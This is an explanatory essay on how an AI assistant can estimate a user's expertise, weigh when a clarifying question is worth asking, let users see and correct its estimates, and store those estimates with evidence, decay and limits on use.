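Even certainty that the user knows about the lock wouldn't justify leaving out the warning, because people can forget what they know when it matters. If an expert forgets about the lock 5% of the time, leaving out the warning has an expected loss of 25. But the wording can change to suit the user. An administrator needs only "check whether this locks writes", while a beginner needs to know what a lock does and that it would be safer to wait until the evening.

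The assistant should also be equally willing to correct a beginner and an expert. Suppose a user suggests normalizing the orders table to put its newest rows first, which won't work. To an administrator, the assistant might write, "Normalizing won't change the row order. Did you mean clustering by date?" If the assistant stayed silent, the administrator might tell a whole team to split up the table. A beginner may need a short explanation of what normalization does and why it would take a lot of work without improving speed.

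## Asking the user and letting the user correct the estimate

An assistant that doesn't know whether to explain something can ask. But answering takes the user's time, so a question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the reply enough to justify the interruption.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the user understands why the customer index doesn't help. As before, a needless explanation carries a penalty of 1 and a missing one a penalty of 4. The average penalty is 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 for explaining at once and 0.4 × 4 = 1.60 for leaving the explanation out, so if the assistant doesn't ask, it should explain. A question that showed whether the user understands would avoid the whole 0.60, because only users who needed the explanation would get it.

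Most questions leave some doubt. With the guess rate of 0.30 and slip rate of 0.05 from the database course, there are four possible outcomes:

| User | Answer | Probability | Reply | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the point | Right | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | Leave it out | 0.57 × 0 = 0 |
| Knows the point | Wrong | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | Explain | 0.03 × 1 = 0.03 |
| Doesn't know it | Right | 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 | Leave it out | 0.12 × 4 = 0.48 |
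| Doesn't know it | Wrong | 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28 | Explain | 0.28 × 0 = 0 |

The total loss is 0.51, only 0.09 lower than without the question. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from lucky guesses. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.57/0.69, or 0.83, barely above the 0.80 threshold for leaving the explanation out.

The cost of interrupting still has to come off:

net value = 0.60 − 0.51 − cost of asking

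If a needless explanation takes a minute to read, a saving of 0.09 equals about five seconds. Few people can read a question and type an answer that quickly, so the assistant should explain without asking.

The same question is worth much more when the estimate is close to the threshold:

| Estimate before asking | Cost without asking | Cost after asking | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
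| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

If the estimate is 0.50, even a right answer raises it only to 0.76, so the assistant would explain either way and has no reason to ask. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this principle to test AI agents. The agent has to make a plan, and a human operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. A program calculates exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan, so nobody has to judge which questions are useful.

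Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models calculate the value of each question before asking it. The models estimated how likely each possible user goal was, simulated the user's answers, and asked only if the expected improvement exceeded a fixed penalty for asking. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules in 18 of 20 comparisons, but it did badly when the penalty was high. In a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses, with a penalty of 0.20 per question, the method scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The models were less well calibrated on diagnoses than on animals, which may have led them to overestimate how informative an answer would be. The penalty was also the same for every question, whereas a fifth question probably annoys people more than a first.

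The timing of a question also affects how much it disrupts the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research that found people at work need time to recover from a badly timed interruption.

Sometimes it is better to answer first and let the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on ambiguous questions, with and without the chance for a simulated user to correct a wrong answer. When corrections were possible, the paper's method asked fewer questions, and its total of questions and corrections fell, while the totals for the other methods rose. Having a model reason for longer didn't replace the value-of-information calculation. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications and its answers improved little. Nobody has yet tried the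 method with real users.

An explanation can work the same way. If typing "why?" is a loss of 0.2 for a user who needs one, the expected loss from leaving it out is only 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, and even a perfect question could reduce the loss by no more than that. But this depends on the user noticing that something is missing, and someone about to spend a day normalizing the orders table won't know to ask.

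### What makes a question informative

Tests such as the GRE and GMAT use computerized adaptive testing, which adapts the questions to the person taking the test. *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010) describes a program that starts with a guess at the person's ability, picks the most suitable question, and revises the estimate after each answer. According to *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), the program usually picks the question that carries the most information at the current estimate.

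If nobody can guess the answer, that is a question the person has an even chance of getting right, as with the graded answers about indexes. Guessing changes the calculation. If c is the chance of guessing correctly and P is the person's overall chance of a right answer, the standard formula is:

information = ((1 − P)/P) × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

| Chance of guessing right | Most informative when P is | Information at that point |
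|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 (four options) | 68% | 0.15 |
| 0.50 (yes or no) | 81% | 0.09 |

So a yes-or-no question reveals at best little more than a third as much as a question whose answer nobody can guess. Yes-or-no questions should also be easier, because someone with a 50% chance of getting one right may simply be guessing.

An assistant can't copy the whole adaptive testing procedure. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) explains that test designers first estimate each question's difficulty from a non-adaptive trial. An assistant that makes up a question on the spot has no such estimate. *From evaluation to learning* (2013) notes that adaptive tests don't account for learning during the test, which is often the assistant's goal. If developers did put chosen questions to some users, the answers would also help them recover a tracing model's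 values, because the questions would resemble the designed practice that makes this possible.

Another difference is that an adaptive test tries to measure ability precisely, while an assistant only has to choose a reply. A hard question about normalization could reveal a lot about a user's knowledge of databases without helping the assistant decide whether to explain the customer index. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked questions simply to reduce uncertainty needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions to give answers of similar quality.

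Suppose the assistant wants to know whether a user understands joins, which combine rows from two tables, such as customers and their orders. It could ask:

- "Do you know joins?"
- "If you join customers to orders, what happens to customers who have never ordered?"

In an invented but plausible example, 95% of people who understand joins say yes to the first question, and so do 60% of those who don't. A "yes" raises an estimate of 0.60 only to 0.70, so the assistant would explain joins whatever the answer, and asking doesn't help. The second question has no obvious answer. An ordinary join drops those customers, and a left join keeps them. If 80% of people who understand joins get this right and 5% of the others do, a right answer raises the estimate to 0.96. The expected loss falls from 0.60 to 0.20, even though one in five people who understand joins gets the question wrong.

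The second question also sounds like an exam, which is a poor way to treat a user who has a meeting at ten. It is better to ask something the assistant needs to know, such as "Should the report include customers who haven't ordered?" The answer determines which join to write, so the assistant would have to ask anyway. If the user replies "yes, so a left join", they have also shown that they understand the difference, while a bare "yes" doesn't change the estimate.

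### An assistant told each user's level

Instead of asking, an assistant can adapt silently. In November 2025, Li and colleagues published a small test of this with users of the business software whose questions they had analyzed. Sixteen people answered two sets of eight questions from the product's certification exams, with ten minutes for each set. They had an ordinary assistant for one set and an adaptive one for the other. The adaptive assistant gave novices simple, detailed answers with steps and examples, and gave experts short, technical ones. The researchers supplied each person's expertise level based on their job and experience, so the test didn't depend on inferring expertise from messages.

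Three experts never used the assistant, which left 13 people. These are their average scores on the questions where they did use it:

| | Ordinary assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Five novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Four intermediate users | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Four experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |

With groups this small, all of these differences could be due to chance. Participants rated the adapted assistant slightly more helpful (3.08 out of 5, against 2.84) and felt a little less rushed, but they also reported more mental effort and frustration, and thought it matched their expertise slightly less well. The adapted answers took longer to arrive, and the ones for novices took longer to read, which was a drawback because participants were timed.

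Later, with no time limit, four of the novices compared pairs of answers to their own questions. They now found the adapted answer more helpful 79% of the time and easier to understand 86% of the time. The percentages fit a total of only 14 comparisons. Still, they suggest that the same person can want a full explanation on one occasion and a short one on another, and an assistant couldn't tell which from an accurate estimate of expertise alone.

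The study also shows that an assistant could have badly misjudged users' expertise from their messages. Novices tended to copy the wording of the exam questions, although the researchers had asked them not to. Their messages were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more technical terms (1.97 on average, against 1.22), and a language model rated the novices' messages as showing more expertise. An assistant relying on those cues would have given the novices the short, technical answers.

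Li and colleagues conclude that users should be able to adjust the length of answers and correct the assistant's estimate of their level. That is a sensible response to the novices' change of mind, but no version of the assistant offered these controls, so the study didn't test whether they help.

### Showing people the estimate

For decades, educational software has let people see and dispute its estimates of what they know. Researchers call a learner's profile an open learner model if the learner can see it, as students could with the Lisp tutor's skill meter. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018) distinguishes models that learners can only inspect, models they can negotiate with the system, and models they can edit freely.

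In a negotiable system by Mabbott and Bull, a student who disagrees with an estimate can propose a new one. The system then shows the student's earlier answers that its estimate is based on. If the student still disagrees, they can change the estimate by answering a set of targeted questions. *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model* (Mabbott and Bull, 2006) reports that many students who tried different kinds of control were less comfortable editing the learner model directly than leaving the final say to the system.

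Kerly and Bull (2008), in *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, tested negotiation with 25 children aged 10 and 11. For each of six science topics, the children saw their own rating of their knowledge beside the system's. Thirteen could also discuss the ratings with a chatbot.

One child answered three of four questions on evaporation wrong and disputed the chatbot's resulting "low" rating. The child asked for more questions and got two right. The chatbot raised its rating to "good", and the child then raised their self-rating to match.

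At first, the two ratings disagreed on an average of 3.9 of the six topics. By the end, the number had fallen by 3.2 for children with the chatbot and by 1.5 for the others, who had answered many more questions. Kerly and Bull treat this as an improvement in self-assessment, but they measured agreement with the system. When the ratings disagreed, the chatbot's first suggestion was that the child change their rating to match the system's. Some children may have judged themselves more accurately by the end, and others may just have given in. A separate test of the six topics would have helped show which had happened.

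Another of Bull's experiments gives better evidence on accuracy. The researchers planted errors in the models of students' knowledge, and the students' edits seem to have made the models more accurate, so people can recognize at least some mistakes in estimates of what they know.

The evidence that open models help people learn is mixed. In *Evaluating the Effects of Open Student Models on Learning*, Mitrovic and Martin (2002) added an open model to SQL-Tutor, a program that teaches database queries. Students who could see their models did no better overall on the final test. Among less able students, those who could see their models scored higher, but a benefit that appears only in a subgroup needs to be replicated. In the smaller of two later classroom experiments with an equation tutor, seeing the estimates and rating oneself improved learning. In the larger one, this helped only when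 students also had some say in which problem came next.

### Which inferences people accept

An assistant's profile of a user can cover much more than schoolwork. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, May 2026) reports how 18 regular ChatGPT users reacted to inferences about themselves. The researchers' own software drew the inferences from each person's chat history and linked each one to the messages it was based on. Participants rated 215 inferences. They picked about half of these themselves, and the software picked the most sensitive of those remaining.

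The 18 participants were mostly curious. They rated 77% of the inferences accurate and gave an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Of the 215 inferences, 22 were both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 were accurate but about something the person didn't want brought up. Participants also commonly complained that some accurate inferences were none of the system's business.

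Many of the errors came from mistaking the content of a task for a fact about the person. The software inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a business course, and took a detail in a pasted job advertisement to be true of the applicant. One participant objected that the system "just holds it as, like, a large core memory" after a single mention.

Participants wanted to correct or withdraw wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones, and have temporary ones expire. They used the linked messages to decide which of these to do. Who would receive an inference also mattered a great deal:

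| Use of the inference | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform improves its conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers choose which ads to show | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools take actions for the user | 2.34 |

These are the stated preferences of a small group who knew AI well, and nobody in the study used the controls they asked for. The inferences covered identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals, with no separate category for how well someone understands a subject. People may mind less if an assistant concludes that they know about indexes than that they are lonely, but they may mind more if it concludes that they are bad at their job.

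### How to keep a stored estimate

These findings suggest storing an estimate as a record that the user can read, with the evidence attached:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Skill | Understands what a database index does |
| Estimate | 0.83, from a starting value of 0.20 |
| Evidence | Said, without prompting, that an index on date would slow down new orders slightly |
| Weight | Multiplied the odds by 19 |
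| Date | 3 November 2026 |
| Permitted use | Choosing how much to explain |

A label such as "database expert" would extend the evidence from one remark to skills the remark didn't demonstrate. Recording the weight given to the remark lets the assistant undo a mistake. If the user says the remark came from a colleague's email, the assistant can divide the odds by 19 and return to a probability of 0.20. If it had stored only "0.83", it couldn't tell how much to take away. The record also stops the assistant from counting the same remark again in the next conversation. Limiting how the record may be used is also a sensible precaution, because stored profiles made some models more agreeable about unrelated matters.

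The date matters because people forget and learn. One simple rule is to let the evidence lose half its weight each year, on the logit scale:

logit now = starting logit + (stored logit − starting logit) × 0.5^(years since the evidence)

| Stored estimate, from a starting value of 0.50 | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant would start explaining indexes to the first user again soon after the first year. The second user's low estimate also fades, because a beginner may have taken a course in the meantime. The one-year half-life is invented. Developers could replace it with a measured value by retesting some users after different intervals, and syntax probably needs a shorter half-life than general principles. Evidence that applies only to a single task, such as a pasted job advertisement, should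 expire when the task ends.

### When the correction is wrong

One objection to letting users correct their profiles is that they may be mistaken or flatter themselves, and there is some evidence for this. When Zapata-Rivera and Greer let 110 children aged 10 to 12 discuss and change estimates of their knowledge of biology, the children tended to raise the estimates more often than they lowered them. Adults' self-ratings have also been a poor guide to their test scores.

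An assistant can meet most of this objection by separating what the user wants from what the user knows. Suppose its estimate for indexes is 0.30 and the user says, "I know all this, stop explaining it." The user is the authority on what they want, so the assistant should stop explaining. As evidence of what the user knows, the statement should be treated like any other claim of expertise. With the invented rates used earlier, it multiplies the odds by 2.7 and raises the estimate to 0.53. The assistant should record that estimate along with a preference for short answers. If it replaced the estimate with 1, it would treat the user's confidence as proof of knowledge, and it might later drop a warning that the user needed.

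Corrections that lower the estimate are safer to accept than those that raise it. If the estimate is 0.90 and the user says "I never really understood indexes", they may be too modest, but believing them risks only a needless explanation.

It is harder to say who should have the final word when the user and the system still disagree. Mabbott and Bull's students often preferred to leave it to the system, but they were using software meant to assess them. Someone who wants a query fixed hasn't agreed to be assessed, and the assistant may well be wrong. Most replies don't require settling the disagreement, because the assistant can give a short answer and the user can ask for more. A check is worthwhile when a mistake would cause serious problems, for example if the same user now wants to add an index to the live orders table during working hours. The assistant could then ask how they plan to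 keep new orders coming in while the index builds. It needs the answer to write a safe command, and a user who does know about indexes will be able to give one.
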